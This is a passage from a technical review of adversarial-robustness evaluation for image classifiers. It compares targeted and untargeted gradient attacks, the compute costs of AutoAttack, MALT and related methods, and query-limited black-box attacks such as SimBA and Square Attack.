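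The choice of attack also changed which training method looked better. Uesato and colleagues trained one network with 500,000 unlabeled images and compared it with a TRADES network of the same architecture. Their network had higher accuracy under the 20-step attack (58.04% against 57.11%) but lower accuracy under the multi-targeted attack (48.99% against 52.58%). The two attacks use different losses and very different numbers of steps, so the reversal shows the risk of relying on weak attacks in general, not only untargeted ones.

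Switching attacks doesn't always change how training methods rank. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared several methods using ten-step PGD in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), and reported that the multi-targeted attack led to similar conclusions. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 0% to 48.58%. With a range that wide, an attack that lowers each score by a few points would preserve the broad ordering, but it could still swap methods with similar scores.

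### Two attacks on many more networks

Croce and Hein tested targeting on a larger scale while choosing the components of AutoAttack. They ran two attacks in both untargeted and targeted form:

- **APGD**, their version of PGD, halves its step size when progress stalls. Here it used their rescaled margin loss.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. At each step it treats the boundaries between the true class and the wrong classes as flat.

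The untargeted versions had five random restarts. The targeted versions attacked the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

Outside MNIST, targeting gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests with APGD and in 29 of 32 with FAB, where two of the three exceptions were ties. These tests covered CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. The untargeted version of FAB required too much computation to run on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

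Across the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, targeting lowered robust accuracy under APGD by a median of 2.75 points and a maximum of 12.48. Under FAB, the median drop was only 0.41 points, probably because untargeted FAB already checks the boundary with every wrong class at each step, so it is less likely to move toward a class that has a high logit but cannot be reached. Checking every boundary requires computing a gradient for every class.

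The largest gain also looks less impressive next to FAB's results. On the network where targeting gained APGD 12.48 points, the four scores were:

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| FAB | 38.88% | 35.41% |

Untargeted FAB found most of the errors that untargeted APGD had missed, so most of the 12.48 points arose because untargeted APGD was weak rather than because targets were needed. Targeted APGD's median advantage across the 24 networks falls from 2.75 points to 0.90 when it is compared with the better of the two untargeted attacks on each network. It still gave the lower robust accuracy on 22 of the 24.

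The targeted attack also uses more steps in the APGD comparison. At 100 steps per run, its nine runs use 900 steps, while the five untargeted restarts use 500. Extra restarts helped little in the 2019 tests, so the additional steps probably explain only a small part of the gain.

The other difference is in the loss. The untargeted version divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This doesn't work for a targeted attack when the target has the third-highest logit, because the numerator and denominator match and the loss stays at −1. Croce and Hein therefore replaced the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Their comparison thus changes both the target and the scaling.

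### Plain and rescaled targeted losses

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, tested the scaling separately by running 20-step targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with seven versions of the targeted loss. The plain logit difference fooled the network on 5,219 of 10,000 images, more than any other version. Croce and Hein's targeted loss fooled it on 5,078. The plain logit difference succeeded on 143 images where Croce and Hein's loss failed, and the reverse happened on only two.

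Dividing by the new denominator therefore made the targeted attack weaker in this test, which suggests that the denominator does not explain the targeted attack's advantage. The test covered only one training setup and short runs. Rescaling can matter much more on other networks. Across 43 of them, Croce and Hein found that the plain margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the rescaled one and never more than 5 points better.

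Gao and colleagues also compared the plain targeted loss with the two standard untargeted losses, again with 20 steps per run. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The scores are attack success rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin | Targeted logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% | 49.13% | 51.36% |
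| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 74.55% | 76.52% |
| SVHN | 41.89% | 45.08% | 47.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 78.78% | 81.19% | 82.97% |

The targeted loss beat the margin loss by 1.8 to 2.5 points on every dataset. However, the targeted attack apparently made a separate 20-step run for each target, while the untargeted attacks made only one run. On CIFAR-10, that would be 180 steps against 20. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with equal compute.

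### The exception of MNIST

On MNIST, untargeted PGD often lowers accuracy more than the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' network with up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy was 88.21% under PGD and 88.43% under the multi-targeted attack, a difference of 22 images in 10,000.

They attribute the reversal to the network's lack of local linearity, which showed up in the singular-value test described in the previous section. They then attacked it alongside two MNIST networks of their own, one the same size and one much smaller. The small network was the most linear of the three:

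| MNIST network | PGD, 180,000 steps | Multi-targeted, 180,000 steps | Multi-targeted, 1.62 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With equal compute, the multi-targeted attack outperformed PGD only on the small network. On the two larger networks, it needed nine times as many steps to roughly match PGD. One would expect this if targeted runs often fail even when their target class is reachable, because extra restarts are then more useful than extra targets.

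The comparison covers only three networks, and the small one differs from the others in robustness as well as linearity. It is far less robust, so it probably has more reachable classes per image. But more reachable classes made PGD more successful in the linear simulations, so this difference should have favored PGD.

Croce and Hein found a similar reversal on a larger set of nine MNIST networks. Untargeted APGD beat the targeted version on six, lost on two and tied on one, despite having fewer runs. Untargeted FAB beat targeted FAB on eight. But all four attacks missed errors. The gradient-free Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than any of them on eight networks and tied for the lowest on the ninth. On one network, it lowered robust accuracy to 88.00%, while the best gradient attack in this comparison lowered it only to 92.15%. For a tester with limited compute on MNIST, adding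 a gradient-free attack would have helped more than choosing between targeted and untargeted runs.

### Switching losses within one run

Targeted runs can stop every restart from following the same misleading gradient, and so can changing the untargeted loss partway through a run. Antoniou and colleagues tested the second approach in 2022 on 25 RobustBench networks. Each attack took 100 steps from the unperturbed image, with no restarts. The alternating attack used cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the margin loss for the last 50, continuing from the point it had reached.

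Switching between the two losses lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet, compared with the better of the two used alone. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than the reverse order on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because cross-entropy gives some weight to every wrong class early on, before the margin loss concentrates on the leading wrong class. Switching between the margin loss and its rescaled version changed almost nothing, presumably because the two are so similar.

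They also tried splitting the 100 steps into two separate 50-step runs, one per loss, and counting the attack as successful if either run succeeded. This resembles a multi-targeted attack, with two untargeted losses in place of the targets. It beat a full 100-step run on either loss alone on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, so adding a second loss helped more than doubling the length of the run did. Switching losses within a single run was better still, by 0.28 points on average, because the second loss could continue from where the first had stopped.

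Antoniou and colleagues compared their attack with the untargeted versions of AutoAttack's components, not the targeted ones. A rough comparison is still possible, because five of their CIFAR-10 networks also appear in Croce and Hein's tests. The table uses RobustBench's names for the networks, shortened where possible. The alternating attack here switches among cross-entropy, margin and rescaled margin, with five restarts and a step size that shrinks during each run:

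| Network | Untargeted APGD, 500 steps | Alternating losses, 500 steps | Targeted APGD, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 52.65% | 49.68% | 49.32% |
| Carmon2019 | 60.64% | 59.67% | 59.54% |
| Hendrycks2019 | 56.96% | 55.13% | 54.94% |
| Zhang2019You | 47.33% | 45.00% | 44.85% |
| Zhang2019Theoretically (TRADES) | 54.04% | 53.19% | 53.10% |

The alternating attack closes about nine tenths of the gap between untargeted and targeted APGD on each network, without using targets. Targeted APGD is still ahead by 0.09 to 0.36 points, but it takes 1.8 times as many steps. The scores come from different papers and the attacks use different step-size rules, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

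Consistent with the algebra in the first section, the table shows that an untargeted attack can reach nearly all of these errors if something keeps its runs from ending at the same peak. This also limits what we can conclude from Gowal and colleagues' equal-budget tests. Their PGD baseline used the same untargeted loss in every restart, so the tests showed that targeted runs beat repeating one loss, but not that they beat every untargeted attack with the same budget.

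## Attacking only a few classes: errors missed and computing cost

A tester usually has enough computing time to attack all nine wrong classes of a ten-class network, but not all 999 of a 1,000-class network. If the only wrong class that an attack could reach is one the tester left out, the attack misses the error and the reported robust accuracy is too high.

### What one image costs

Each gradient step takes two passes through the network, so an image that survives the whole attack costs

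$$\text{passes} = 2 \times \text{steps} \times \text{restarts} \times \text{targets}$$

With 100 steps and one run per target, the cost per image is:

| Dataset | Wrong classes | Nine targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1,800 passes | 1,800 passes |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 1,800 passes | 19,800 passes |
| ImageNet | 999 | 1,800 passes | 199,800 passes |

According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), testing a network on ImageNet with 1,000 PGD steps per image takes as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of training (an epoch is one run through the training images). By the same comparison, an attack on all 999 wrong classes, which takes 99,900 steps per image, equals almost 10,000 epochs.

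Steps and restarts are often easier to cut than targets. The multi-targeted attack that Gowal and colleagues ran for the TRADES leaderboard took up to 360,000 passes per image and lowered robust accuracy to 53.07%. Croce and Hein attacked the same network at the same budget with one 100-step run per target, or 1,800 passes, and measured 53.10%. The attacks also differ in their losses and step-size rules, but the first found only three more errors in 10,000 images while using up to 200 times as much computation.

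### Stopping at the first success

Any wrong answer counts as an error, so the attack can stop attempting an image as soon as it succeeds with one target. It uses at most 200 passes on an image if it succeeds with the first target, and the full 1,800 only if it fails with every target.

Robust networks take the most computation to test. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted AutoAttack's passes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for 35 networks. The most robust network, with 65.88% robust accuracy, required 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes. The least robust, with 1.35%, required 3.1 million forward and 2.3 million backward passes, about a twelfth as many in total. AutoAttack makes up to 9,727 passes on an image that survives the attack, and at that rate the 6,588 survivors on the most robust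 network would need 64.1 million passes. That matches the measured total, so the images that were successfully attacked must have added very little.

Reordering the targets and shortening the list therefore save different amounts of computation. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and 500 of them survive an attack on nine targets that takes 200 passes per target. Those 500 images need 900,000 passes in any order. The other 350 need 70,000 if the first target always works and 630,000 if only the last one does, so a perfect order saves at most 37% of the worst-case total. Cutting the list to three targets reduces the passes for the 500 surviving images to 300,000. But if the list is short, the order also determines which errors the attack misses.

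### Ranking classes by their logits

Testers usually rank the classes by their logits on the unperturbed image. This takes one forward pass, which they have to run anyway to check that the network classifies the image correctly.

Gowal and colleagues tested multi-targeted attacks with short lists of target classes on three ImageNet networks, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. They made 20 runs of 200 steps toward each target and gave untargeted PGD the same total number of steps. With only two of the 999 wrong classes as targets, the multi-targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy than PGD on all three networks. Under PGD, a network with extra denoising layers had appeared more robust than the standard version, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack. The tests did not measure how many errors targeting the other 997 classes would have added.

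Gao and colleagues measured what a short list misses on datasets where they could attack every class. Their minimum-margin attack works as follows:

1. Rank the wrong classes by their probabilities on the unperturbed image and keep the top few. (Logits give the same order.)
2. Run up to 20 gradient steps toward the highest-ranked class, using the plain logit difference as the loss and halving the step size when progress stalls.
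3. If the network now misclassifies the image, stop. Otherwise repeat step 2 with the next class on the list.

They compared lists of three and five classes with an attack on every wrong class:

| Dataset | Classes attacked | Success relative to the full attack | Time relative to the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 9 | 99.13% | 33.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 9 | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 99 | 99.49% | 3.11% |
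| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 99 | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 3 of 9 | 98.78% | 33.33% |
| SVHN | 5 of 9 | 99.67% | 55.49% |

The times almost exactly match the share of classes attacked, which suggests that this comparison did not use early stopping. With both the short list and early stopping, the three-target attack took 23.64% of the full time on CIFAR-10, 1.49% on CIFAR-100 and 22.22% on SVHN. Early stopping saved the most time on CIFAR-100, where only about 23% of images survived. If survivors need three runs and all other images need one, the average image takes 49% of the time of three runs, close to the measured 48%.

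The 1% missed at a 99% success rate matters when attacks differ by fractions of a point. In a related test with a fixed step size, attacking three targets instead of nine raised the measured robust accuracy by 0.42 points on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on CIFAR-100 and 0.61 on SVHN. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing PGD with an equally long multi-targeted attack lowered measured robust accuracy by only 0.46 points. Attacking only three classes may therefore lose much of the benefit of targeting.

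### Three percent of AutoAttack's time

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the three-target attack took 126 seconds and left a robust accuracy of 46.69%. Standard AutoAttack, which uses targeted forms of two of its attacks, took 5,970 seconds and left 46.12%. The three-target attack thus took 2% of the time, but its score was 0.57 points too high. The gap was 0.45 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.79 on SVHN. Gao and colleagues say that the three-target attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time, but they compared it with a version that used untargeted forms of those two attacks. That version took 3,885 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network and left 46.43%.

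The three-target attack saves time by using fewer kinds of attack, fewer steps and fewer targets. To see what each of these costs, we can compare results on CIFAR-10 networks that Gao and colleagues trained on adversarial examples from different attacks. The scores are robust accuracies in percent, and the pass counts are for an image that survives:

| Test | Passes | Trained on PGD examples | Trained on margin-loss examples | Trained on three-target examples |
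|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 targets, 20 steps | 120 | 46.69 | 46.77 | 47.86 |
| 9 targets, 20 steps | 360 | 46.21 | 45.36 | 47.16 |
| 9 targets, 100 steps | 1,800 | 46.12 | 45.22 | 47.02 |
| AutoAttack with targeted forms | 9,727 | 46.12 | 45.26 | 47.09 |

Nine targets at 100 steps matched or slightly beat AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's other attacks added nothing here. Cutting the steps from 100 to 20 raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14 points, and then cutting the targets from nine to three raised it by another 0.48 to 1.41 points. On these networks, a tester short of compute should cut steps before targets. Using nine targets at 20 steps also takes less compute than using three targets at 100 steps, which would take 600 passes.

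In the shortest test, which used three targets, the network trained on margin-loss examples scored slightly higher than the one trained on PGD examples, but with nine targets it scored almost a point lower. This may be because the margin loss always targets the highest-scoring wrong class, so training on it protects better against the top-ranked wrong classes than against those ranked lower.

### Why the highest logit can be the wrong choice

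Logits show how far a wrong class is behind the true class, but not how quickly a perturbation can close the gap. In the one-input example from the theory section, class 1 is 0.6 behind and gains 0.5 per unit of change, while class 2 is 4 behind and gains 4.2. Ranking by logits puts class 1 first, but class 1 needs a change of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which exceeds the budget of 1. Class 2 needs only 4/4.2, or about 0.95. A tester who attacked only the top-ranked class would therefore miss the successful attack on class 2.

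The same problem seems to occur in trained networks. Gao and colleagues tried ranking the classes by their logits after a quick attack instead of on the unperturbed image. A single gradient step of size ε reduced the gap between attacking three and nine targets from 0.42 to 0.24 points on CIFAR-10, from 0.61 to 0.23 on SVHN and from 0.41 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100. With 20 steps of PGD, the gaps shrank to between 0.06 and 0.13. They considered these improvements limited and recommended using the unperturbed image because it needs no extra computation. But the single step seems worthwhile, since it closes roughly half the gap and adds only about three passes to an attack that can take 120.

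The untargeted version of FAB takes the slopes into account. At every step it checks the boundary with every wrong class, which requires one backward pass per class. Croce and Hein explain that time and memory therefore grow in proportion to the number of classes. A 100-step run takes about 1,000 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 input values, the gradients at one step contain about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at four bytes each.

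The targeted version of FAB considers only the boundary between the true class and one target, so each step needs one backward pass. Nine targets at 100 steps each need 900 backward passes, whether the network has ten classes or 1,000. AutoAttack uses this version, but it chooses the nine targets by their logits, without using the slopes.

### MALT: one slope calculation at the start

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proposed computing the slopes once, on the unperturbed image, and using them to choose the targets. Their method, MALT, has four steps:

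1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Compute each candidate's score by dividing its logit gap by the length of the gradient of that gap:

$$s_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_j \rVert_2}$$

3. Sort the candidates, with the lowest score first.
4. Attack up to nine of them in that order with AutoAttack's targeted PGD, and stop at the first success.

(Melamed and colleagues print the gap with the opposite sign, which makes it negative for every wrong class. Read literally, the minimum in their lemma would then select the most distant class. Their proof makes clear that they mean the size of the gap.)

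The MALT paper proves that for a linear classifier, the class with the lowest score can be reached with the smallest Euclidean change to the input. Moving a distance $t$ along the gradient, the fastest direction, closes the gap by $t$ times the gradient's length. The distance needed is therefore the gap divided by that length, which is the class's score. If the class with the lowest score is out of reach, so are all the others. One target would therefore be enough on a linear classifier, whereas the guarantee in the theory section needed a run for every wrong class. MALT attacks nine classes because real networks are only roughly linear.

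The Euclidean length is the right divisor for an $\ell_2$ budget, but all of MALT's published tests use $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Write $a$ for the gradient of $z_j - z_y$. As the theory section showed, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise this difference by $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$, so the smallest budget that closes the gap is

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The two scores can rank classes differently. Suppose an image has two pixels and two wrong classes, A and B, each one logit behind the true class. The gradient is (3, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B. The Euclidean lengths are 3 and 2.83, so A has the lower MALT score, 0.33 against 0.35. But an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move both pixels by the full budget at once, so it needs a budget of 0.25 to reach B and 0.33 to reach A. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can reach only B, but MALT would attack A first.

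The two scores can rank the classes differently only when some classes' gradients are more concentrated in a few pixels than others. Melamed and colleagues report no test of the $\ell_\infty$ score, so its practical benefit is unknown. Computing it needs no extra passes, because MALT has already computed the gradients.

### The errors that MALT adds

On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, MALT found errors by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the top nine classes, so they never tried either one.

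Such cases were rare when Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine robust networks, four for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points, or at most seven more errors in 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and three in 5,000 ImageNet images.

The CIFAR-100 comparison also favored MALT somewhat. Because MALT's results vary from run to run, the MALT paper reports the best of five runs, while its AutoAttack scores come from the RobustBench website. To limit the effect of luck, the paper counts only additional errors toward classes outside the nine highest logits. For ImageNet, it uses scores from its own rerun of AutoAttack.

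These small gains suggest that the nine highest logits already include a reachable class for almost every image that has one, though both attacks may instead be missing many of the same errors. Melamed and colleagues repeated the test on one ImageNet network with all the wrong classes as candidates instead of 100, which took about 2,800 passes per image instead of 1,900. Robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. The larger pool evidently didn't lead to better choices, but the attack still tried only nine classes per image. Attacking all 999 wrong classes would be a more direct check, but would take about 105 times as much computation as MALT.

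MALT also depends on the slopes staying similar between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. On two trained networks, they found that the gradient hardly changed in random directions within the budget but changed more in the direction an attack takes. For the picture where the 52nd-ranked class won, the logits changed less linearly than in their other examples. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, MALT's ranking is least reliable on the images where AutoAttack fails, which may help explain why MALT finds so few additional errors.

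### Where the fivefold speedup comes from

Melamed and colleagues describe MALT as five times faster than AutoAttack. Their pass counts for a surviving image are:

| Part of AutoAttack | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Targeted PGD, nine classes | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB, nine classes | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
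| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

MALT takes 1,900 passes, 100 to rank the candidate classes and 1,800 to attack nine of them. AutoAttack takes 5.1 times as many. Almost all of the saving comes from dropping three of AutoAttack's four attacks, not from MALT's ranking. AutoAttack's targeted PGD, run alone with the usual logit ranking, takes 1,800 passes and would be 5.4 times faster than the full set. Square Attack alone accounts for about half of AutoAttack's passes. A better order can save some time on images where the attack succeeds, but none on images that survive.

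The measured speedup was 4.9 to 5.2 times on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack succeeded on a larger share of the CIFAR-100 images before reaching its slowest parts, so there was less time to save.

Croce and Hein's earlier results suggest that targeted PGD with the ordinary ranking would have done nearly as well as MALT. On two CIFAR-100 networks and two ImageNet networks, the score from targeted PGD alone was within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack score. Gao and colleagues' results with a nine-target attack support the same conclusion. On four networks, their attack with 100 steps per target took 18% to 27% as long as the targeted AutoAttack and never gave a higher robust accuracy.

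Dropping the other attacks is much riskier when a network's gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defense whose outputs change abruptly as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 32.34% under targeted PGD, 20.44% under Square Attack alone, and 18.50% under all four attacks together. On MNIST, too, Square Attack found errors that the gradient attacks missed. The networks in the MALT comparison all came from the top of RobustBench, so they had already been tested with AutoAttack. A tester with a new defense doesn't know in advance whether its gradients are reliable, and so has more reason to run all four attacks.

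Targeted FAB was still weaker with target classes chosen by MALT's ranking. On the ImageNet network where MALT with PGD left 59.84% robust accuracy and AutoAttack left 59.90%, MALT with targeted FAB left 60.64%.

### Cutting images, steps or restarts instead

A tester can also save time by skipping difficult images instead of unlikely classes. Adaptive Auto Attack (Liu and colleagues, 2022) is an untargeted attack that uses the margin loss. Before each restart, it sorts the remaining images by how close they are to an error, sets aside a growing share of the furthest ones, and then runs more steps on the rest. The images it sets aside count as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value.

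Each run also begins with a few mildly targeted steps, which push the logits in a partly random direction with a large weight on one randomly chosen class. After the first run, the attack adjusts the signs of some weights to match what has already worked on the same network.

Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every network in their main comparison, by about 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. On the most robust network, it made 6.7 million passes in total. Attacking nine targets for 100 steps each would have needed 11.9 million passes for the images that survived the attack alone. As with the alternating losses in the previous section, an untargeted attack with varied runs did very well.

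Liu and colleagues also ran a multi-targeted attack with only three targets, giving it and ordinary PGD 500 steps each. Robust accuracy was 0.14 and 0.21 points lower under the three-target attack than under PGD on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.09 points higher on a third. On the fourth, it was 50.92%, compared with 52.98% under PGD. Adding the better starting points lowered the three-target result on that network to 38.41%, and also dropping difficult images lowered it to 36.74%. Most of the missed errors therefore came from poor searches rather than too few targets.

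Ending unproductive runs early also saves time. *Stop Walking in Circles!* does this by detecting cycles. PGD with a fixed step size is deterministic after its random start, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same path. Stopping there gives the same results as a full run. The same check should work for each run of a multi-targeted attack with a fixed step size, and it would help most with images that survive the attack, which otherwise use every step. It applies less directly to AutoAttack's PGD, which changes its step size during the run.

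Conjugate-gradient attacks combine the current gradient with earlier search directions. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents them as a way to explore varied outputs within one run instead of restarting for each target.

Attacks that need little computation matter most for very large tests. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduces a test set of about a million images, on which AutoAttack could need up to 9.7 billion passes. The paper proposes a single attack that measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits, and reports that it can beat the best existing single attacks. Gao and colleagues had found no advantage in using probabilities for targeted attacks. In their 20-step CIFAR-10 test, attacks using a probability margin succeeded on 47 fewer of the 10,000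 images than attacks using the plain logit difference.

AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but some researchers run a reduced version to fit their compute budgets. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the steps from 100 to 40 and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, which it attributes to borderline images surviving the weaker attack.

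The smaller sample also adds uncertainty. At a robust accuracy of 60%, a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images gives a standard error of about 0.85 points, larger than most of the gaps between three and nine targets. This sampling error can raise or lower the score, but a tester can calculate its likely size. Leaving out targets can only raise the score, and the tester can't know by how much without attacking the missing classes.

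## Attacks limited to queries

The targeted attacks described so far need the network's gradients, and therefore its parameters. Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service can only send in images and read the answers. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides such attacks into score-based attacks, which receive the probability of every class, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the predicted label. Each image sent is a query, and queries cost money. Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, so an attack that needed 100,000 queries would have cost $150 per image.

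A multi-targeted attack is hard to run under a query limit, because dividing the queries among nine targets leaves only a ninth of them for each run. The attacker usually has enough queries for only one search per image and has to decide whether to target a specific class and, if so, which one.

### How SimBA and Square Attack search

The attack that Guo and colleagues proposed, SimBA, builds up a perturbation from small random steps:

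1. Pick an unused direction at random from a fixed set. A direction can be one color value of one pixel, or a faint wave pattern across the whole image.
2. Add a small step in that direction and query the network. If the true class's probability has fallen, keep the step.
3. Otherwise subtract the step instead and query again. If the probability has fallen this time, keep that.
4. If neither helps, drop the direction. Go back to step 1 until the network makes an error or the budget runs out.

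A round takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses larger changes. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes that shift the color values up or down by the full ε. For each later query, it picks a square at a random position and gives each color channel in it a new shift of +ε or −ε. It keeps the change only if the loss improves, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. The default loss is the margin loss, whereas SimBA uses only the true class's probability.

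Both attacks are random searches with a rule for keeping changes. Choosing a target alters only the rule.

### What a random target costs

Both papers also report attacks with a targeted goal, in which the network must predict one randomly chosen class. These are the average numbers of queries on ImageNet:

| Attack | Network | Any wrong class | Random target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | ResNet-50 | 1,665 | 7,899 |
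| Square Attack | Inception v3 | 197 | 4,584 |

With a random target, SimBA needed almost five times as many queries as it did without a target, and Square Attack needed 23 times as many. Almost every attack succeeded, but the targeted ones had higher query limits. Square Attack could use up to 100,000 queries per image with a target and 10,000 without one.

The targeted Square Attack still needed fewer queries than the five other attacks in the comparison, the best of which averaged 6,662. But under an $\ell_2$ budget, it failed on 33.5% of images within 60,000 queries, while its two competitors failed on about 25%.

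For these targeted runs, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss on the target class. The targeted margin loss compares the target with whichever other class has the highest score, and they found that it wasted queries. They suspect that with 1,000 classes the highest-scoring competitor keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. A tester running an untargeted attack can avoid the problem by using the plain logit difference.

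### Class drift

An untargeted attack can have the opposite problem. It can lower the true class's probability without settling on one competing class, which is the class drift mentioned in the theory section. Tariolle and Yger try to prevent this in *Opportunistic Target Selection*.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.50 and the leading wrong class has 0.20. A random change lowers them to 0.48 and 0.14. SimBA keeps this change, although the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.34. Another change takes them to 0.51 and 0.27. SimBA rejects it, although the gap has shrunk to 0.24. A rule that kept only changes that raise the leading wrong class's probability would have made the better choice both times.

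Tariolle and Yger modify existing attacks to start untargeted and, after a short phase, target whichever wrong class then has the highest probability. The attack then keeps only changes that raise that class's probability. It never changes its target, but any wrong prediction still counts as a success. In the main experiments, the attack fixed its target once the same wrong class had been the most probable for ten accepted steps in SimBA or eight in Square Attack. Switching after a fixed number of iterations worked just as well, whether that number was 5 or 500, and they recommend this simpler version.

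### Five networks, three attacks

The lock was tested on five ImageNet classifiers with standard training, using 100 images for each and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks were SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, which uses pairs of queries to maintain a running estimate of the gradient. Square Attack used the cross-entropy loss instead of its usual margin loss, to make it prone to drift.

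Each attack ran in three modes: untargeted, with the lock, and with an "oracle" target. The oracle target is the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed ends up in, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. Five networks, 100 images, three attacks and three modes make 4,500 runs. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations per image and Bandits had 5,000. (For SimBA, 10,000 iterations can mean about 15,000 queries.)

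These are the success rates in percent, without and with the lock:

| Network | SimBA | SimBA, lock | Square | Square, lock | Bandits | Bandits, lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 46 |
| ResNet-18 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 35 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 81 | 94 | 25 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 24 |

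On ResNet-50, the lock raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. The oracle target gave 70% and 95%, so the lock achieved nearly all of the available gain. The gains were significant for each of the five random seeds used in repeat tests.

The result depends heavily on ResNet-50, though. Across all five networks, the lock gave SimBA 40 more successes in 500 images, 27 of them on ResNet-50. Square Attack gained 13, all on ResNet-50. Tariolle and Yger suggest that the lock helps most where attacks are difficult, but difficulty explained only 3.6% of the variation in the iterations saved. ResNet-50 is also not obviously difficult to attack. Zheng and colleagues found it more vulnerable to query attacks than ViT-B/16, on which Square Attack reached 100% without the lock.

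### Commitment or the right class?

Locking the attack onto a class both picks the class and commits the search to it. To separate these effects, Tariolle and Yger targeted a random wrong class on ResNet-50. Success fell from 43% for untargeted SimBA to 14%, and from 81% for untargeted Square Attack to 53%. Committing to a poorly chosen class is therefore much worse than letting the search drift between classes.

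They then removed the untargeted phase and aimed from the first query at the leading wrong class on the unperturbed image. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images, compared with 80% with the lock, and Square Attack succeeded on 96% either way. The lock's scores here are higher than the 70% and 94% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the comparison within this test is reliable. Running five untargeted iterations before switching to a targeted attack raised Square Attack's success rate to 99%.

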